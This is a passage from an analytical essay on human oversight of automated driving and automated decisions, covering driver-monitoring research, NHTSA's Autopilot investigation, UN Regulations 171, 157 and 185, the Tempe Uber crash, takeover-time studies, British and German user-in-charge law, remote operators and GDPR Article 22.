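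Research on glances away from the road often uses a threshold of two seconds. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 finding by Klauer and colleagues that longer glances at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The drivers in that study were steering for themselves, though. Looking away for longer is usually less dangerous when the car holds its lane, which is presumably why drivers then take more long glances.

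A 2021 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined how this behaviour develops. Ian Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for four weeks. Ten of them had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. After a month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

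Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive mainly through monitoring systems, which detect inattention and issue reminders. In 2024 the IIHS reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. Reminders escalated less often after the first week, because drivers had learned how long they could wait before responding. But around the time of the reminders they also looked away more, took their hands off the wheel more and did more unrelated things. The IIHS researchers concluded that reminders are very effective at changing behaviour but had not made these drivers more attentive. With 14 drivers the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is what one would expect when a tug on the wheel is enough to stop a reminder.

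The same institute rated the safeguards on 14 Level 2 systems that year and found 11 poor. It also found no convincing evidence that such systems prevent crashes. The NTSB said much the same about hands-free systems in 2026, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

### The federal case against Autopilot

In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, opened an investigation after Teslas on Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board had already criticised Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" after a fatal crash in 2018. By June 2022, NHTSA had evidence that drivers in most of the crashes under review had complied with the alerts from Tesla's monitoring system (Carrier Management, 2022).

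NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. It set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was too thin. Most of the rest fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. Fourteen people died.
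- In 145 the car lost its grip, typically on a wet road.
- In 111 the driver had turned the wheel enough to cancel the automatic steering, apparently without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving.

Investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and for more than ten seconds in 19. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

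These figures do not show that Autopilot makes crashes more likely. The sample leaves out attentive drivers who braked in time, so some late braking is to be expected. NHTSA also had no reliable crash rate, because Tesla's cars mostly send data about crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and only 18% of crashes known to police involve an airbag. The review gives much better evidence that the monitoring does not measure engagement, since the system can count a driver as engaged while a visible obstacle approaches for ten seconds.

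NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. It also objected to how Autopilot responded when drivers adjusted the steering themselves. In other makes, lane-centring paused when the driver nudged the wheel and then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched its steering off, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. The name "Autopilot" was also a problem because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

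In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". This is the most important point in the case for human factors, because it treats predictable misuse as a defect in the car. A software update added more prominent alerts and extra checks when drivers used automatic steering off controlled-access highways or near traffic lights. Teslarati reported that the update also suspended drivers from the feature if they repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention.

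Four months later the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a recorded injury, and reports that the agency's own preliminary tests raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released related updates outside the recall. The agency's *Recall Quarterly Report* for the end of 2025 lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars as updated. That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't show whether drivers were paying attention.

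In September 2026, Claims Journal summarised federal action on Tesla without mentioning any result from this inquiry. It described two newer investigations of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Level 2 system that also handles junctions and traffic lights. One, opened in October 2025, concerns more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. The other, which NHTSA escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars and examines whether FSD fails to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. The article also reported a congressman's letter about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos don't indicate how common this is, but if genuine they show that at least some drivers can still get past the monitoring.

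### Timings in UN Regulation 171

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator looks for defects afterwards. In Europe an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets out the approval rules for Level 2 systems in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which came into force that September.

The regulation's introduction describes complacency almost as a psychologist would: the better the system, the more the driver trusts it and the less the driver supervises. It therefore requires the car to monitor both hands and eyes, and sets the latest time for each response. Above 10 km/h, the limits add up as follows, counted from the moment the driver looks away or lets go:

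| Response | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s or 20 s |
| Instruction to take control | 13 s | no separate limit |
| Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 18 s | 25 s or 30 s |

If the car has to start such a stop more than once, the driver must be locked out of the system until the car is next started. The regulation also covers some of the tricks that the IIHS drivers learned. Looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road, a glance back must last at least a fifth of a second to count, and the manufacturer must have a way of dealing with drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods.

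The five-second limit is far more exact than the duty to keep a train engineer "in the loop", and an inspector can check it with a stopwatch. But five seconds may be too long. At 130 km/h a car covers about 180 metres in that time. In 50 of the 109 crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, so a driver who looked away just as it appeared could have hit it before the first warning was due. UNECE also concedes that monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

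The regulation's introduction lists the ways to check a system: audits of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars in use. It does not mention an operator validation test, in which ordinary drivers would use the finished system long enough to get bored.

The rules have loosened quickly. The 2024 text left the paragraphs on hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car blank. A later draft, the 02 series of amendments, allows both. The car could overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on everywhere else, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this moves the driver from approving each manoeuvre (level 5) to having a few seconds to object (roughly level 6).

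When the UNECE working party discussed the draft in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. According to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies in the previous one, which does not answer the question. Norway welcomed the draft's stricter driver monitoring but worried that the new freedoms brought Level 2 too close to automated driving. The working party adopted the draft and sent it on for a vote in June.

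### Hands-free approvals in Europe

European drivers can already take their hands off the wheel in some cars. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, BMW has approval for hands-off motorway driving with automated lane changes, and Ford has approval for its BlueCruise system under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law. That article covers technology that does not fit the existing rules. According to the Finnish agency Traficom, the applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require.

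RDW used the same route in April 2026 to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW, data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving and a comparison with Teslas that lacked the system. RDW has also made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly.

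RDW said that by June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents. That is reassuring about gross faults but is weak evidence about deaths. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so an average group of cars would very probably have driven the same distance without a fatal crash. In April RDW said that strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it said only that the system was at least as safe.

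ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that no public evidence supports even the claim that the system contributes positively to safety, and that drivers can set it to exceed the speed limit. RDW replies that type approval involves commercially sensitive data that it cannot always publish. RDW is probably right about the law, but nobody outside the process can therefore check the comparison on which the approval rests. RDW also says that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so the American investigations are only indirect evidence against the European version.

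Nearly a dozen countries have since approved Tesla's system nationally, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. A committee of member states may vote on EU-wide approval on December 15, 2026, and France has said it will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The European Commission wants further safety changes first, writes Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. If the vote passes, EU law obliges the Commission to propose matching amendments to Regulation 171, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, so an exemption for one manufacturer would become the starting point for the general rule.

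### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was trying to build a car that would need no driver, but in the meantime an employee had to sit behind the wheel and supervise, just as the driver of a Level 2 car must.

The employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television programme on a phone. The NTSB found she had looked down repeatedly during the trip and looked up only about a second before impact. Her lawyers later said she had been listening to the programme and looking at work messages on another device.

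The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and discarded her previous path each time, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. When the software detected an imminent collision, it delayed braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to avoid needless emergency stops. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The system first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

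In its 2019 report, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and not adequately addressing operators' automation complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. It prohibited phone use and recorded operators on camera, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

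Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Does the moral crumple zone fit?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when a technological system fails, an operator who had limited control over it can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's main cases are the reactor crew at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

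Vasquez resembles them in what happened afterwards. The NTSB found failings throughout the company, and one employee was prosecuted.

Vasquez had a much better chance of preventing the accident than the Three Mile Island crew, who were working hard with a misleading panel. Nothing misled her about the road, the brake pedal worked, and the NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. The vigilance decrement does not excuse her either, because it explains why people who are trying to watch miss things, and she was not watching.

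A defender of the label can reply that control over the brake is too narrow a test. Uber had one person do a dull job for hours at a time, with a system that nearly always worked, and rarely checked on her. The IIHS volunteers also became less attentive within weeks in their everyday driving. If most people in a job will eventually stop doing it properly, the employer has more control over the outcome than any one worker does.

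That is a good argument for blaming Uber more, but it does not show that Vasquez deserved less blame. She was streaming television, which most operators who lose concentration do not do, and two parties can each be fully at fault for the same death. Elish's definition depends on limited control, so the label does not fit Vasquez well. It does describe how the prosecution worked out for Uber, which makes the concept more useful here for asking who escaped blame than for defending the person who received it.

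### A jury divides the blame

Civil courts can split responsibility, which the Tempe prosecution could not do. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla argued that the crash was therefore entirely his fault.

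In August 2025 a Miami jury put two thirds of the responsibility on McGee and one third on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The law firm WSHB, which defends companies in such cases, calls the verdict the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The jury found Tesla partly responsible even though McGee's inattention was as plain as Vasquez's.

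Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the case as pending, filed a brief asking the court not to impose a duty on carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the driver was mainly to blame.

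The objection to the punitive award is easier to accept, because a jury can find a design inadequate without finding that it deserves punishment. The Chamber's argument about standard features would have broader consequences. American rules set no minimum for driver monitoring, so if carmakers only have to match what their competitors already provide, a weak industry standard would protect every company that meets it.

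## Cars that ask the driver to take over

Level 2 drivers must watch the road, and often fail to. A Level 3 car removes that duty while the system is driving. The driver may watch a film, and has to drive again only when the car issues a signal called a transition demand. By then the driver may have ignored the road for an hour, so the out-of-the-loop problem is built into the design. Safety depends on whether the car issues the demand when it should, and whether the driver can drive properly by the time the system stops driving.

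### What Regulation 157 requires

The main international rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. It first capped speed at 60 km/h. Amendments raised the cap to 130 km/h in January 2023, but only for cars that can change lanes by themselves to reach a safer stopping place. Drivers can switch the system on only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic.

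Once switched on, the system must do all the driving, including emergency braking. It must recognise every situation where it needs to hand back control. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the transition demand early enough that the car could stop before the exit if nobody responded. For roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling off a truck, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It must also issue the demand immediately if a fault stops it from meeting the regulation.

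The car must continuously check that the driver is available to take over. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also detect at least two separate signs of availability in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it can't, it warns the driver immediately, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep could therefore go about 45 seconds before the car asked for a takeover. This test is much looser than the five-second limit on looking away in a Level 2 car, because a Level 3 driver only has to be awake and in position.

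The demand to take over combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration. The car's own screens also stop showing whatever the driver was watching, but this does not affect a phone or a book. Within four seconds the demand must become more insistent and include vibration. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver has not taken over, the car may begin to stop by itself, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

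This stop is called the "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The system then stays off until the driver restarts the car.

If the driver only grips the wheel, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive before the automation ends. Looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors is enough. The driver can also end the automation by holding the wheel and braking harder than the system is, and the United Nations text does not require an attention check in that case. A driver startled by the alarm could easily do this.

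### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres every second. If it holds that speed until it begins to stop, and then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal maximum for this manoeuvre, an unanswered demand runs as follows:

| Time since the demand | Distance covered | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | The demand begins |
| 4 s | 144 m | The demand must have escalated |
| 10 s | 361 m | The car may begin to stop |
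| 19 s | 524 m | The car is stationary |

The driver has ten seconds to take over, which protects against a sudden handover, and braking takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. A car approaching its exit at this speed must therefore issue the demand more than half a kilometre beforehand. If a lost load is 200 metres ahead, there is not enough distance to wait for the driver, and the system has to brake or steer around it without help.

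In experiments, drivers take much less than ten seconds on average to take over. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis, and *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reports that their data included 519 mean takeover times. Across studies, the means range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds, according to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. People were slower when they had been holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes, which Level 3 automation allows.

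A mean also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and a safety rule has to allow for them. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) measured non-urgent takeovers, which took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow ones. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) recounts that, for this reason, they urged researchers to report the whole distribution. On the timetable above, the car would have stopped, possibly in a motorway lane, before the slowest driver took over. But these drivers had no reason to hurry, so some of them probably took their time and would respond faster to an insistent alarm.

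Most of this research comes from simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* notes that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially, so the figures are better for comparing conditions than for setting a legal time limit precise to the second.

### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

Takeover time usually means the time until the driver first steers, brakes or switches the automation off. It is a poor measure of how well the person then drives. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues had drivers resume control in a simulator, either at regular intervals or after they had looked away from the road for some time. In both cases, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane. A car at 130 km/h travels 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres in that time. Steering settled better when the handover came at a predictable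 time, which suggests that drivers can take over more easily at a planned exit than at an unexpected roadworks site.

Drivers can take hold of the wheel before they understand the scene because the two tasks are so different. Moving a hand to the wheel is a trained movement that an alarm can trigger almost automatically. To understand the scene, the driver has to look at the road ahead and the mirrors, work out which vehicles are closing in and how fast, and guess what triggered the alarm. For example, a driver whose lane is closed ahead may have both hands on the wheel after three seconds and still not know that a lorry is alongside. The natural reaction, swerving out of the lane, would then cause a crash.

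In work published in 2016 by Kathrin Zeeb and colleagues, drivers who had been writing an email, reading or watching a video got their hands back on the wheel about as fast as drivers with nothing to do, but then steered less well. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* concludes from this work that takeover time alone does not show that a takeover was safe.

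Regulation 157 addresses part of the problem. Checking the driver's gaze makes it more likely that the driver has looked at the road before the car hands over control, and the car may keep helping with the steering afterwards while it gradually reduces its support. But the check cannot show whether the driver has understood what is happening on the road. Ten seconds is a reasonable minimum for getting an awake adult back to the controls, but it is too short for regaining full command of the car, and the research gives no reason to think otherwise.

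### The user-in-charge in British law

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the handover part of British criminal law. It lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if the car can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it in case they need to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car doesn't qualify, however well it drives, because its driver must monitor it. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible to the regulator for how each authorised car drives.

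Some authorised cars will still need a person on board. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge", meaning someone who is in the car and in a position to control it but is not doing so while the self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The authorities have to pursue the company instead. The user-in-charge must still be fit and licensed to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition.

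The car returns responsibility to the user through a transition demand. The authorisation must provide for a demand the user can perceive, followed by a transition period long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it. The car must keep driving safely and legally throughout that period. When the user takes control, they become the driver again. If they do nothing, their immunity ends when the period runs out, but the car must still be able to deal safely with their failure to respond.

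The Act's approach fits human-factors research better than most laws on supervision do. The user-in-charge doesn't have to notice the machine's errors, and the length of the transition period is set when each feature is authorised, so evidence about real users can inform it. But legal responsibility transfers instantly, while driving skill takes half a minute to return. A person who responds promptly, after three seconds, is legally the driver during the period when Merat's drivers were still weaving. Courts judging what that person does next should compare them with a careful driver who has just looked up, rather than one who has been watching the road for an hour.

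Motorists will benefit from this only once ministers have made the detailed rules and cars have passed the test. The government called for evidence on those rules in December 2025. At that time, it aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. It planned to introduce permits for pilot taxi and bus services with no user-in-charge earlier, in spring 2026.

Germany legislated earlier and requires more of the driver. Since 2017 its Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to turn their attention from the traffic while an automated system drives, but it still treats whoever switched the system on as the driver. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts them, or when "obvious circumstances" should tell them that it can no longer cope. The second duty gives some protection if the car fails to detect that it has reached its limits. But it is hard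 to reconcile with permission to look away, because some circumstances are obvious only to someone watching the road. A burst tyre would probably count as obvious, since someone reading a book would feel it, but faded lane markings should not. In 2021 Germany added rules for cars that need no driver within approved areas. These cars must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre remotely.

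### What the new UN rules say about fallback users

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on motorway-type roads. On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a Global Technical Regulation and a parallel text, UN Regulation 185, which cover automated driving generally. Both require a car to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

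Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on July 30, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. The global text reaches countries such as the United States by a slower route. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory is expected to start its own process for bringing the rules into national law, but can decline if it explains why.

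Both texts divide automated driving features into those that need a "fallback user", who must take over on request, and those that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by a vehicle security company, explains that a car that needs a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If there is no fallback user, or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the texts as an important step, but said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they do not definitively validate the technology and will need further refinement.

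Several governments already think the handover rules too weak. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, proposed a set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. They want the system to:

- suspend films and other distractions that it provides as soon as the handover begins, as Regulation 157 already requires
- accept a user as "suitably engaged" only if that person is in a position to work the controls and has responded appropriately to the handover
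- reduce its own control gradually as the user takes over, and take control back if the car is not being driven safely.

The last proposal is the most valuable because it would support drivers during the half-minute of unsteady steering that Merat and colleagues observed. But two parties would then be controlling the car at once, and after a crash a court would have to decide which of them was driving.

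The accompanying guidance takes a step towards an operator validation test. A European Commission proposal from April 2026 says that participants in a manufacturer's tests should reflect the range of likely users and should not all be engineers. It also encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants. But according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a companion proposal on tests of the fallback response removed the references to user numbers and statistical methods. The number of participants matters most in those tests, because a dozen volunteers are unlikely to include a driver who needs 25 seconds to take over.

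### Remote staff

A car with no fallback user on board may still request human help over a data link. The UN texts leave the remote helper's role largely undefined. According to a submission described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft of Regulation 185 refers to remote matters 19 times but defines only one of them, remote termination. In May 2026, the working group listed remote assistance among the subjects the first version does not address.

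A British paper from October, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, sorts remote work into four kinds. Remote termination disables the automated feature until someone lifts the ban. Remote fleet management means observing vehicles. In remote assistance, a person supplies information while the car drives itself, and in remote driving, the person drives. The paper also suggests possible new rules for how a car must behave when expected help does not arrive. Proposed UN guidance similarly describes "remote intervention" as support with decisions, such as how to pass an obstacle, while the system performs the whole driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

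The distinction matters for responsibility, but a remote assistant can still cause an accident. *Automated vehicle safety reforms*, by Australia's National Transport Commission, gives the example of an assistant who checks a route the car has suggested and confirms that it is suitable. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same level as the benefits officer who confirms a recommendation. The assistant may be worse placed than a Level 3 driver, having seen nothing of the journey before the call and having only the car's cameras to go by. An assistant who handles dozens of sensible requests an hour also has good reason to expect the next one to be sensible.

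Some national laws go further. France requires remote operators to hold a driving licence for the type of vehicle concerned and separates their role from that of supervisors, who check that operators follow the procedures, according to DGITM (2024), the French transport directorate. A driving licence is poor evidence that someone can judge a junction from a video feed within seconds. A simulator test with realistic calls would be much better evidence. In the United States, NHTSA may issue voluntary guidance on remote assistance, among other topics, and its comment period runs until July 2027.

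### Why carmakers are leaving Level 3

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot became the first Level 3 system approved under these rules, in Germany in December 2021, and was later sold in Nevada and California. The company has since dropped it from the new S-Class, launched in January 2026, and from the revised EQS. Mercedes' technology chief, Jörg Burzer, admitted that the system was of limited practical use, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Drive Pilot worked only in heavy motorway traffic, by day, in good weather and on mapped roads, at up to 64 km/h in the American version. German buyers paid €5,000 to €9,000 for it, and Americans paid $2,500 a year.

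Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that BMW has dropped its Level 3 system from the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, though it continues to develop the technology. Stellantis shelved a Level 3 system before selling it. 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) points to the burden of taking responsibility for the driving. The company has to test many more rare situations and carry the legal risk, for a feature that customers seldom get to use.

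Carmakers are still pursuing Level 3. In October 2025, General Motors announced that it would sell a car with "eyes-off" motorway driving in 2028, and in December China issued its first permits for Level 3 cars, for two models on specified roads. But in Europe, the two companies that brought Level 3 to market no longer offer it on the flagship models that introduced it.

Engineers had argued for skipping the level long before sales figures were available. They reasoned, as Bainbridge had, that a system good enough to let people stop paying attention will leave them unready when they have to take over, so a car should either keep the driver involved or work without one. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, came to this view after it lent employees cars that drove themselves on motorways in 2013. Cameras filmed the employees putting on make-up, using their phones and sleeping. John Krafcik,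 then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had dropped the feature for this reason and aimed for cars that never ask the driver to take over.

Makers of Level 3 systems can reply that Google's employees were supposed to be supervising, whereas a Level 3 car doesn't rely on supervision. It checks that the driver is awake, gives ten seconds' notice, keeps driving during that time and stops if the driver doesn't take over. Mercedes also accepted responsibility for crashes that happened while Drive Pilot was driving. Mercedes says it left Level 3 because the system wasn't useful enough, and BMW says it left because demand was too low, so neither has conceded that people can't take over safely.

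The reply works for handovers that the car can predict. If a motorway exit is two kilometres away, a driver who takes half a minute to settle is a nuisance at worst. The reply is weaker for a hazard that the system does not recognise, because the driver gets no ten-second warning and nobody is watching the road. Drive Pilot kept that risk small by operating only at low speeds and in narrow conditions, but those limits also made it hard to sell. A Level 3 car that is useful at 130 km/h in the rain would need much better evidence that it can detect when it is reaching its limits.

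For now, Mercedes is replacing Level 3 with a Level 2 system that handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights under the driver's supervision. Burzer expects Level 4 cars, which need no driver, to enter series production only after 2030, according to 凤凰网. Evidence about how Level 2 drivers behave suggests that supervising is harder to do well than taking over when the car asks.

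## European data protection law on solely automated decisions

European lawmakers first restricted automated decisions because they thought it wrong for a computer to judge someone without any human being considering the case, even when the computer is right. People who supervise reactors, trains, aircraft and cars, by contrast, are there to prevent accidents. The restriction is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It covers important decisions that software makes alone, so its reach depends heavily on how much a person must do before the software no longer counts as acting alone.

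### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France adopted the first version of the rule on solely automated decisions in its data protection law of January 6, 1978. Under Article 1, computing must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. Article 2 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

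The European Commission took up the idea in 1990, when it proposed common data protection rules. In the explanatory memorandum, it said it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, which they could not influence if an institution looked only at their "data shadow". In an amended proposal two years later, the Commission added that a computer's output seems so objective that an official may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Software could assist, but "human judgment must have its place". The Commission gave the example of an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test.

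That nearly describes automation bias, seven years before Skitka's experiment. But the Commission mainly criticized the employer because nobody had judged the applicant, whether or not the test had picked the right person. Lawyers usually describe this as a concern about dignity.

The proposal became Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which courts seldom applied. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a credit score fell outside the article if a person made the final decision on the loan.

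The GDPR, which replaced the directive in May 2018, addresses accuracy more explicitly. Under recital 71, part of its preamble, organisations that profile people should use sound statistics, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. These measures mostly concern the data and the software. The human's role is to intervene when the affected person asks and to hear that person's side.

Human review at the benefits office can aim to ensure that someone considers the applicant, or to catch errors. An officer who reads the file, listens and then agrees with the software meets the first aim, even when both are wrong. The officer helps with the second only if they correct bad recommendations more often than they spoil good ones, and a second program might do that better. An officer who confirms refusals without reading them meets neither aim. The research on vigilance and automation bias therefore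 weakens the second justification much more than the first.

### What Article 22 covers

The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The court set out three conditions that a case must all meet for Article 22 to apply.

There must be a "decision". The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.

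The rule applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Regulators and courts have rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which any human contribution, even a click on a button marked "confirm", would take a decision outside the rule.

Finally, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person "similarly significantly". Refusing a disability benefit has a legal effect. Recital 71 lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of decisions that affect people similarly significantly. In one of its 2023 rulings on Uber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that automated ride allocation and fare setting also meet this test, because drivers' incomes depend on them.

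The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains, although the article is worded as a right. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, tighter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data. A benefits office that wanted to fully automate disability claims would need a law that permits it, a substantial public interest and suitable safeguards.

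Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people have at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In SCHUFA, the court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide the same rights.

A human can be involved before the decision, which takes it outside Article 22, or afterwards, as a safeguard when the person affected asks for it. If an employee approves each refusal, the prohibition no longer applies, and neither do the special rights to human intervention and to contest the result. This gives organisations an incentive to have an employee approve everything, since that is the easiest way to avoid these rules.

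### Authority and competence

The EU's national data protection regulators state in joint guidelines, revised in February 2018 and later endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and must consider all the relevant data. The regulators expect much the same of someone who reviews a decision afterwards, who must also consider any new information the affected person supplies.

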